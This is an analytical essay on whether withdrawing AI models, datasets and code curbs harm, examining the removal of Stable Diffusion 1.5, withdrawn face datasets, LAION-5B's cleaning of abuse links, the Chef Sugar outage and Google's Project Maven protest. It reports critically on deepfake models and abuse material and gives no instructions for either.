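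Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. The next day, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". But ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* noted that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public. Safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum had asked Hugging Face similar questions and believed that their pressure had worked, but Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down.

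Runway's account could be true. The company left Hugging Face entirely and, in a note on its empty page there, says it no longer maintains an account and directs visitors to newer open image models. A company tidying up old research might do the same, though the awkward questions researchers began asking that week may have influenced the timing. If misuse played no part, the deletion was not a withdrawal in the sense used here. Either way, Runway did not publicly tell other developers that the model was too dangerous to host, so a signal effect was unlikely.

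A community account with one member put the model back on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page shows that the account last updated its two models on 6 and 7 September 2024, so the replacement was in place within about nine days. Other users also posted copies, and one of them, ZXC172, labelled theirs an archive in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. The model also stayed on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the IEEE Spectrum writers that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

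Monthly downloads from Hugging Face were still above 3 million in early 2025. In November 2025 the community copy had 2.36 million, about 39% of the figure before the removal. Broken links may explain some of the decline. In July 2025 aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help because Runway's old address no longer worked, and another user recommended the community copy. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 was three years old by then and had better competitors, so its downloads would probably have fallen anyway. The figures also count downloads rather than people.

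### Derivatives that outlast the original

Besides copying the original model, users add to the problem by making their own versions. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted versions designed to depict real people. They first collected the 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The tag almost always meant that a model produced realistic images of an identifiable person. Some of these people were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

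The researchers gathered 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer model, Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that few people used. They read each name and description and judged that 2,083 variants were for making deepfakes. Of these, 2,008 (96%) targeted women.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not measure how many of the models people used for pornography. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The totals also omit models that people kept or shared privately.

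About 80% of the celebrity models used a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which the user trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust a model's weights, instead of retraining all the weights. Some creators needed only 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial advertised that the training took 15 minutes on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

A LoRA file needs a full model to adjust, but not necessarily the original one. People also run LoRAs made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on fully fine-tuned versions of it, each of which contains a complete set of weights. Even if Runway had been able to remove every copy of the original, those versions would have kept many of the LoRAs usable. Users did not need a substitute, however, because re-uploads kept the original available.

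Hawkins and colleagues cannot show what Runway's deletion changed, because most of their download period came before it and they did not separate Stable Diffusion 1.5 from later versions. Their monthly figures do suggest it would have had little effect, because people who made celebrity models got a better base, Flux, in August 2024, the same month as the deletion. Uploads of celebrity models jumped, and in December users added almost 2,400. That month, 44% of the new LoRAs for Flux on Civitai were deepfakes.

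Civitai had more control over the derivatives. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on models of real people. Users organised on Discord to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had identified fewer than 200 deepfake variants there at the end of 2024. The 5,000 are equivalent to only about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two sets do not match exactly, and other copies may be on private computers or smaller sites, but the ban may have made most of the collection harder to get. Hugging Face has grounds to remove the re-uploaded models, because its rules already prohibit content published without the consent of the people it represents.

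## Face datasets and LAION-5B: withdrawn data that stayed in use

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that Runway deleted, was trained on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset. LAION-5B's creators had taken it offline eight months before Runway deleted the model. Datasets are even harder to recall than models because people copy them, make new datasets from parts of them and train models on them. The copies, new datasets and models can all stay in use after the original is gone.

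A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a model learns. For face recognition, developers train a neural network on many labelled photographs of each person until it can determine whether two new photographs show the same face. Researchers also use datasets as benchmarks, testing each new method on the same pictures so that they can compare scores. A researcher who switches datasets can no longer compare new scores with earlier ones, and so has a reason to keep using a dataset after its owner withdraws it.

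### Three datasets taken offline

In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million photographs of faces gathered from the web without the consent of the people in them. Many of those people were fairly ordinary citizens, despite the dataset's name. The same year, researchers at Duke University published DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on campus, to test software that follows several people from one camera to the next.

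The researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated Microsoft's dataset and DukeMTMC. Military researchers and Chinese surveillance firms had used Microsoft's dataset, according to Fortune (2019). Both datasets went offline in April 2019. Microsoft told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over" and that the employee who ran the site had left. In June, one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper. The team had broken the rules of the university's ethics board by filming outdoors and by releasing the data without protections. DukeMTMC's own website was taken down, with no explanation left in its place.

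The third dataset, Tiny Images, held 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels wide. Its creators had labelled them automatically with nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. In June 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the labels included racist and misogynist slurs. VentureBeat reported that the two researchers suggested checking the labels, as the creators of ImageNet, a dataset of larger pictures, had done. The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it instead. In a letter that TNW (2020) reproduced, they explained that the pictures were too many and too small for anyone to be sure of removing everything offensive by hand. They promised not to put the dataset back online, and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

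Owners who withdraw a dataset rarely ask people to stop using it. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six datasets that their owners had removed or repaired after criticism, and only the Tiny Images team had told users to stop. Shortly after the New York Times suggested that the face dataset MegaFace might break an Illinois privacy law, its owners announced that the dataset's goals had been met and that maintaining it would be a burden.

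### What 946 papers used

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Princeton researchers Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured what happened after the withdrawals. From a list of 54 face and person datasets, they chose the two most cited of those withdrawn, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a popular dataset from 2007 that was still available.

Peng and coauthors first identified derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and LFW, meaning datasets and trained models that other people had made from them. In December 2020 they collected the papers that cited each dataset or one of its main derivatives: 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW. From each group they sampled 20% or 400 papers, whichever was smaller, spread across the years of publication. Peng then reviewed the 946 sampled papers and recorded which dataset or model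 each had used, since many papers cite a dataset without using it.

| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models trained on the dataset | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample was one-fifth of the papers, so scaling up these totals gives about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in the year after the withdrawals. The true numbers are probably higher because the researchers knew they had missed some derivatives, but some of the 2020 papers must have reported work that began before April 2019. The count shows that withdrawal did not end the datasets' use. Withdrawal may still have reduced it, but the count can't show how much use there would have been if both datasets had stayed online.

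The DukeMTMC figures hint that withdrawing a dataset can reduce its use. Peng and colleagues could not find a surviving copy of the full original, and only one sampled paper from 2020 had used it, compared with 13 from earlier years. MS-Celeb-1M was easier to get because somebody had re-uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it. But most researchers had never needed the original DukeMTMC. They used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for testing whether software can recognise the same pedestrian on another camera. This derivative stayed online and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses, so removing it would have mattered far more than removing the original.

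Deletion did make the data harder for some people to get. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people looking for the two datasets. One was from a student writing a thesis on recognising pedestrians, who was "stuck in the process of finding quality data" because the papers on the subject all used DukeMTMC. Neither owner had asked people to stop using the data, so the student could reasonably have thought the files were missing because of a technical problem.

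### Models and licences that outlived the data

Peng and colleagues also found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of which were still available. Half of the 26 uses of such models involved ArcFace, a face recognition model from the InsightFace project, which later made the face-swapping model used in roop. Someone who downloads ArcFace benefits from Microsoft's photographs without having a copy of them.

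Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the dataset or anything derived from it. Only three of the 21 repositories kept the non-commercial condition. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. One forum user said that nearly everyone assumes a dataset's licence doesn't cover models trained on it, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" if it did. When Microsoft closed the website, the official copy of the licence disappeared too, so people who still had the data could no longer easily check what they had agreed to. In the accounting formula, this counts as a small loss of restraint, because so few people were obeying the licence.

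### Twenty-one repositories or four projects

A later count seems to show a steep fall in the use of MS-Celeb-1M. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, found four projects using the dataset on 10 December 2022. They compared this with the earlier figure of 21 and concluded that the use of withdrawn datasets was decreasing.

The two counts are not comparable. Peng and colleagues looked for repositories that offered any of six types of model trained on the dataset, while Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset's name. Their search on GitHub turned up no machine learning systems, so they searched Google for the name together with "GitHub". They found 13 repositories this way and classed four as systems that used the data. A repository offering an ArcFace model may barely mention MS-Celeb-1M, so a search by name could easily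 miss it. Detecting a decline would require going back to the original 21 repositories or repeating the sampling of papers for later years, and nobody seems to have published either.

Another, more useful figure from Chen and colleagues covers the most popular computer vision projects on GitHub. Of the 116 that stated which datasets they used, six (about 5%) used a withdrawn one.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists but does not measure it for these datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes the use of withdrawn datasets in peer-reviewed papers as "not uncommon". Retracted scientific papers, which spread in a similar way, have been counted more recently. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training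 language models. In 79% of sampled cases, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

### How LAION cleaned its dataset

The non-profit LAION built LAION-5B from a public crawl of the web. The dataset has 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a link to a picture with a piece of text. It contains no pictures, so developers who want to train a model have to download them from the links.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication. However,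 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such material might get into their datasets.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To find the links to remove, it used hashes, short codes computed from a file that identify it like a fingerprint (LAION, 2024). Two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied hashes of 16.2 million known abuse images and links. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had already computed hashes for the pictures in its dataset in early 2023, to stop anyone from swapping in false pictures later, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspect links. It found and removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million. Many of them were probably dead by then.

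LAION then removed entries more broadly, using a classifier that had already scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Nearly all the identified abuse images scored above 0.99. For the "research" version, LAION removed the roughly 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. For the "research-safe" version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed about 176 million, including most of the pornography.

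The broader cut also helps people with old copies, who can compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from it. If LAION had published a list of only the 2,236 links, it would have given abusers a directory. Instead, those links are hidden among tens of millions of other removed links, most of them harmless.

### What the cleaning could not reach

The hashes LAION used match only identical files, so the comparison would miss an abuse image that someone had resized or saved again. The lists also covered only what the organisations knew about by July 2024. LAION's upper bound of 2,236 therefore applies only to known material, and the dataset may contain abuse images that nobody has reported. The broader cut probably removed some of these.

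Removing abuse material from old copies of the dataset depends on the goodwill of the people who hold them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures "absolutely" had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures against it. That gives an honest laboratory a strong legal reason to clean its copy, but LAION can't check whether anyone has done so. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the pictures.

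Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it stayed in circulation. Partnership on AI (2024) reported in a November case study that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in the dark-web communities devoted to such images.

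Even a model trained on the cleaned data might be able to make images of child sexual abuse. Thiel thought that the abuse material had some influence on Stable Diffusion, but that the model could also combine what it had learned separately about sexual activity and about children. The "research-safe" version should reduce this risk because it leaves out most of the pornography.

A regulator can sometimes make a company delete trained models. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Ever delete the face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures, as well as the pictures of users who had closed their accounts. The commission could do this because one company held the models and the pictures, so a similar settlement would have been little use against 21 repositories with different owners.

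### Removing a dataset or replacing it

After August 2024, researchers who needed LAION-5B could get a safer version from LAION itself, while those who needed DukeMTMC had to find a copy, use a derivative or give up the comparison with earlier work. A safer replacement removes the legitimate reason to look for the old version. LAION also kept maintaining its dataset, whereas Microsoft and Duke stopped maintaining theirs. LAION now asks people who download the dataset for their affiliation, which might help it warn them if someone finds another problem. These advantages are plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many users moved to the new version or cleaned their old copies.

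Replacing a withdrawn dataset has its own weaknesses. LAION-5B had no official version for eight months, and researchers who could not wait had only old copies. Unrepaired copies can also circulate for years. ImageNet's creators removed over 600,000 pictures with potentially offensive labels in 2019, but Luccioni and colleagues found that people were still sharing the earlier version.

Whether an owner can repair a dataset depends on where the harm lies. LAION could remove a few thousand illegal links, or even 176 million entries, and still have a useful dataset. Removing entries could not have repaired MS-Celeb-1M, because the objection applied to every photograph of a person who had not agreed to be in it. A replacement would have needed new pictures of people who had consented. The owners of Tiny Images judged that they could not reliably repair it. Even so, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two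 small datasets that other researchers had drawn from it, stayed in wide use. That may be harmless, since their categories are things like cats and lorries, but when Luccioni and colleagues wrote, no one had systematically re-examined the datasets related to Tiny Images.

### Looking after a dataset until the end

Peng and colleagues concluded that datasets need stewardship throughout their lives because the harm often appears long after release. They use LFW as an example. In 2010 the best system scored 84.5% on it, too low for most practical uses. Only 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. LFW's owners added a warning against using it to judge commercial products in 2019, twelve years after its release.

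Peng and colleagues propose that a dataset's creators state whether the licence covers trained models, require permission for unusual derivatives, watch for misuse and change the terms when necessary. Creators who withdrew a dataset would give the reason wherever copies or derivatives remained available. Conferences would ask authors to name the datasets they used and check that none had been withdrawn. Some creators objected that they already get little credit for their work and that more duties would put people off. Peng and colleagues assume goodwill and leave malicious users outside the proposal's scope.

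Luccioni and colleagues worked out the last stage in more detail. To deprecate a dataset is to declare officially that people should stop using it. They propose that its owners publish a report with six parts:

- the reasons for the decision
- a plan for ending access and dealing with derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for who may still see the data, such as auditors
- a check by conferences that new papers do not use it

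A permanent identifier would let people find this report even after the data was gone, and a central register would list every deprecated dataset. Both would have helped the student on Reddit. At the time, only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a permanent identifier.

Luccioni and colleagues describe a hypothetical laboratory that emails everyone who downloaded its face dataset, using the addresses it kept. The laboratory also leaves the data online for 30 days after the announcement. This gives users time to object but also to make copies, so an owner worried about misuse would do better to close access first and hear appeals afterwards. Luccioni and colleagues do, however, allow faster action where the harm is urgent.

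*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommended that sites hosting datasets run a similar process. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposed also letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups deprecate a benchmark, which would help when the original developers have abandoned it or don't want to admit a fault. All these measures mainly affect people who publish research. A company can train a product on a withdrawn dataset without citing it, and neither a conference nor the dataset's owner is likely to find out.

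## Chef Sugar and Project Maven: withdrawal used as pressure

LAION took its dataset offline so that people would stop using the data. Others withdraw to change an organisation's decision, and they can succeed even if the technology stays available. In 2019 a programmer deleted Chef Sugar, code that the software company Chef relied on, because Chef was selling to a US immigration agency. A year earlier, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Both companies promised not to renew the contracts, but the government work continued with other suppliers.

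### A day without Chef Sugar

Chef, a Seattle company, sold software that sets up and manages servers automatically. A former employee, Seth Vargo, had written Chef Sugar, a free add-on that simplifies the instructions people write for it. On 17 September 2019, an activist publicized on Twitter Chef's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which many people condemned for separating children from their parents at the border. Business Insider reported that the contract was worth $95,500 for one year. Vargo told Motherboard that he could not be "complicit" in what ICE was doing.

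Chef Sugar was a "gem", a package written in the Ruby programming language, and Chef's customers downloaded it automatically from RubyGems, a public library. Two days later, Vargo removed the other owners' access and took down Chef Sugar and several other gems. Servers that already had the gems kept working, but those that tried to download them failed. In a notice on the project's page, *Chef Sugar* (Vargo, 2019), he apologised to users and offered to restore the code if Chef cancelled the contract. Neither Redmon nor the founder of roop had made such a demand when he left.

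Chef's own timeline, published the next day, lists the first reported failures at 7:30 a.m. (Chef, 2019). By 10:47 Chef had republished the gems under new names. The code's Apache licence allowed this, but Chef wanted the original names back because other programs used them to request the gems. It sent RubyGems the dates of Vargo's employment and an agreement he had signed, as proof that it owned the code he had written there. RubyGems accepted the claim that evening. The last of the original gems returned at 11:50 the next morning, about 28 hours after the first failures.

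One renamed copy lasted much longer. RubyGems' *chef-sugar-ng* (2020) shows that it first appeared on the day of the removal, received updates until November 2020 and had over 4 million downloads, many of them probably by automated systems. If Vargo's only aim had been to keep his code from ICE, he would have failed within hours. Chef did not name the customers whose systems broke, so it is unclear whether ICE was among them.

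### Chef changes its mind

Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, at first defended the contract. In an email to staff on the day of the outage (Crist, 2019, *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors*), he called family separation wrong but said he had made a "principled decision" to work with government institutions whatever their policies. He did not think Chef should choose among agencies, and he denied that the contract's value was his reason.

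Chef's chief technology officer, Corey Scobie, argued the next day that withholding better software from an agency does not change the policies it has been ordered to carry out. GeekWire, which reported his argument, added that bad software can hurt migrants. In its example, border officials were struggling to reunite families partly because their program could not record that separated relatives belonged together. The warning is fair, but the example does not apply well to Chef, because a tool for configuring servers would not have added a way to record family relationships.

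On 23 September, four days after the outage began, Crist announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) when they expired over the following year. The company would donate an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from both contracts to charities helping the affected families, and would write an ethics policy for judging customers. It would fulfil both contracts until they expired, so Vargo did not get the cancellation he had asked for.

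Crist thanked employees who had argued for the change over the past year. He told Bloomberg more bluntly that the company "needed to move out of the spotlight" and that he had feared for his employees' safety. The outage alone cannot explain the reversal, because Chef had already fixed it. But it had made a tweet about a small contract into news by causing problems for Chef's customers, including many with no connection to ICE.

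It is uncertain whether Chef kept its promise, because nobody seems to have published evidence that the contracts lapsed, that Chef renewed them or that it made the donation. On 8 September 2020, around when the contracts were due to expire, the software company Progress announced that it would buy Chef for $220 million, according to its lawyers, WilmerHale (2020). Activists would have had little power to hold a new owner to Crist's promise.

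Some programmers wanted a way to refuse such customers in advance. In September 2019, the month of Vargo's protest, the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids using software to harm people. Later versions refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Open Source Initiative objected that such a licence does not meet its definition of open source. The definition bars restrictions on use so that companies can build products from hundreds of packages, which they could hardly do if every author added moral conditions. Such conditions could also let an author who supported ICE ban charities that help migrants.

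An ethical licence would probably not have helped Vargo anyway. If Chef owned the code, as RubyGems accepted, only Chef could choose its licence.

### Google and the drone video

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and classify objects and people in drone footage. Redmon objected to this kind of military use. Google's part in the programme became public in March 2018. The company said its software only flagged images for human review, and told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Leaks then showed that senior executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year (The Intercept, 2019).

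According to Fortune (2018), an internal petition asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 employees had signed by April. By mid-May the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures, and Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen people were resigning. One of them had raised concerns internally but felt that leaving was "the strongest possible statement". More than 90 academics supported the protest in an open letter.

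Google replied, much as some open-source developers do, that it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help. That was a reasonable point about the code, but the Pentagon presumably needed the help it was paying for.

On 1 June 2018 Google decided to let the contract expire in March 2019. Pichai also published a set of AI principles that June. They ruled out building weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (Computer Weekly, *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*), and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google did not agree to the petition's demand that it stay out of military work altogether. In December 2022 it was one of four companies to share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud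 contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

### Maven after Google

Lawfare reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019, and that the Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, interrupting maintenance that had continued despite the protest.

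By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. Microsoft began similar work in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, for about $30 million and $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. In December 2019, The Next Web (2019) described the data-analysis company Palantir as continuing the work Google had left. This was a simplification, because Palantir had been working with the Maven team since 2018 on a different part of the programme, a platform for displaying the video and the objects the AI had found in it.

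That platform became the Maven Smart System, which now combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets much faster. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five military commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). The Pentagon raised the spending limit to more than $1 billion in 2025. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

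The officials who gave these figures were promoting the system, and they did not estimate how many targets US forces would have struck without it. The war created much of the recent demand, and Google might have expanded the programme just as quickly, so the growth does not show that the protest backfired. But it does show that the Pentagon obtained the technology despite Google's refusal.

### The pledge and the deal of 2026

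Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years. In February 2025 it removed both that pledge and its pledge on surveillance, saying it needed to support the national security of democracies. The protesters had won a long commitment, but management could cancel it without asking them.

In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that almost 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before it was final, and that the total later reached about 1,000, but Google went ahead. Under the agreement, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said that this wording did not oblige the Pentagon to comply. One legal researcher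 concluded that Google would have to remove safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

### Where the leverage came from

Chef and Google could both give in at little expense, and neither had to break a contract. Chef's contracts had at most a year left, and the one with ICE was small. Google's had nine months left and was worth $9 million, although giving it up also meant losing the larger business executives hoped for. By 2026, refusing the Pentagon had become much riskier. When the AI company Anthropic rejected the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

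Publicity mattered in both earlier protests, but it was harder to focus on one company in 2026. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also agreed to them. OpenAI faced a customer boycott, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement attracted less attention, although legal experts thought its terms were weaker.

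Both companies also depended on people they could not easily replace. Chef could do without Vargo's gems after a few hours, but it needed the goodwill of outside programmers and customers for as long as it sold software based on open-source code. Google had to recruit scarce engineers, and the staff who signed the 2018 petition warned that Maven would damage the company's "ability to compete for talent", according to Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened this kind of pressure, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers.

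Because employees coordinated, the Google protest grew far beyond the resignations. More than 300 people signed the petition for each one who quit, so most protesters used what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice (complaint from inside) rather than exit. The resignations may have made the petition's warning about talent more believable, but they were not the only cause of the result. Vargo removed the code alone, but he too benefited from activists who had found the contract and colleagues who had spent a year arguing against such work.

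The companies then made such protests harder to repeat. Chef promised to do all it could to prevent a similar outage. After Maven, Google closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, according to the same former employee. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that in 2026 many staff did not know about the Pentagon deal. A successful protest can therefore leave later protesters with less leverage.

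### One company's conduct and the total activity

Vargo and the Google protesters changed what Chef and Google agreed to do. Reducing immigration enforcement or AI-assisted targeting overall would have required many more suppliers to refuse, or the government to change its policy.

Chef was a very small supplier to ICE. In the 2020 fiscal year, which began a week after Crist's reversal, ICE spent more than $20 million on Microsoft products and services and more than $24 million on Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Seeks Large New Cloud Contract Involving Microsoft, Amazon*. Chef's contract was worth about 0.2% of those two amounts combined. ICE would still have had most of its technology even if it had never replaced Chef's software.

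Chef's decision did have some effect as a signal to others. Mijente, a Latino advocacy group, called Chef the first technology company to publicly cut ties with the immigration agencies under such pressure, and urged Palantir to follow. Palantir had already agreed to extend its contract through 2022. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reported that Microsoft employees circulated a letter in October 2019 against the ICE contract held by GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. The Chef case may have encouraged them, but Microsoft staff had already protested against work for ICE in 2018.

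The same dispute returned in 2026, after the fatal shootings of two US citizens in Minneapolis increased opposition to the government's deportation campaign. More than 900 Google employees petitioned the company to end its contracts with ICE and CBP, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). More than 1,400 people at Salesforce asked their chief executive to cancel any potential business with ICE. The French technology company Capgemini said it would sell its US subsidiary, which has an ICE contract, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). If the buyer keeps the contract, the sale will end Capgemini's involvement, but ICE will still have the same supplier.

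## What the cases share and where they differ

Vargo won a promise from Chef and the Google protesters won one from Google, but other people soon supplied what they had withheld. The table compares these two cases with the other eight. In the safeguards column, an arrow separates the positions before and after the withdrawal.

| Case | Withdrawn | Still available | Successor and time taken | Safeguards | Documented signal effect |
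|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Redmon's future work | All code and models | YOLOv4, 2 months after his announcement | None → Ultralytics reviews military and surveillance sales | None found |
| DeepNude | The app | Users' copies | Cracked copies within 5 days, Telegram bot in 2 weeks | Price and "fake" label → free, label removed or removable | None found |
| roop | Founder's future work | All code | roop-unleashed (already under way), Deep-Live-Cam within about 2 months | Nudity check → kept by some, dropped by others | None found |
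| GPT-2 | Full model, for almost 9 months | Smaller versions | OpenGPT-2, 189 days | Weights withheld → open download | Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back models |
| VibeVoice | Code and larger model | Smaller model, users' copies | Fork, same day | Disclaimer and watermark → unknown | Probably Microsoft's own safer next model |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway's official copy | Other copies and derivatives | Community copy, about 9 days | Removable filter → unknown | None found |
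| MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC | Official datasets | Derived datasets, trained models | MS-Celeb-1M re-upload in under 2 months, DukeMTMC derivative already online | Microsoft's research-only licence → rarely kept | Unknown |
| LAION-5B | Official dataset | Users' copies, trained models | LAION's cleaned version, 8 months | Illegal links present → known ones removed | Unknown |
| Chef Sugar | Vargo's packages | Installed copies | Chef's renamed copy, about 3 hours | None → none | Chef promised to drop two contracts (outcome unknown) |
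| Project Maven | About a dozen employees, then Google's contract | Google's existing algorithms | Microsoft and others, from 2019 | Human review, according to Google → unknown | Google's weapons pledge, until 2025 |

Where the code, weights or data were already public, someone else was usually supplying or extending them within two months. With GPT-2, this took more than six months because outsiders had to build their own version. Keeping software working takes years, though, far longer than the minutes needed to post a copy. People took on that work for both YOLO and roop, which studies of ordinary projects show is unusual.

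### How often a project outlives its developers

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examines 1,932 GitHub projects. They were drawn from the 500 most-starred in each of six programming languages, after unsuitable ones were removed, such as those with less than two years of activity. The paper estimates each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. In practice, at least half of a project's files have one of these core developers as a main author. In 57% of the projects, the truck factor was one.

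In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left. New developers then took over 128 of these (41%). A single person was enough in 86% of the rescues, and 64% came within a year. Of the 33 rescuers who answered a survey, 17 had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Five said they had struggled to get access to the main repository.

An owner who archives a project creates that last obstacle on purpose, which pushes successors towards forking it. Avelino and colleagues did not count forks, so by their measure roop would have died, although Deep-Live-Cam now has more than three times as many stars as roop had.

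Their method also misses projects that stopped completely. It counts a developer as gone only if someone else changed the code at least a year after that developer's last contribution. If a project's only developer left and nobody changed the code afterwards, the project was not counted. Leaving out these projects makes the 41% too high, while ignoring forks makes it too low, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

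Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 mostly smaller projects, each with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors. They counted developers as gone after a year without contributions, whether or not anyone else carried on. About 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new one. The gap between 27% and 41% partly reflects the different definitions, because a developer who contributes nothing for a year may just be taking a long break. Earlier research they cite put a departed developer's chance of returning at 35–55%.

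The two studies also differ on which projects recover. Among the popular projects, the survivors were younger and had fewer developers than the rest, while in the larger sample they were older and had more contributors. A maintainer therefore can't predict from a project's age or size whether someone will take it over.

Most projects do not find a successor at their original address, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a harmful project to end, but people go on using abandoned software. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues examined 28,100 widely used packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found that developers abandoned 15% of them between 2015 and 2020. Only 18% of the projects that relied on an abandoned package removed it.

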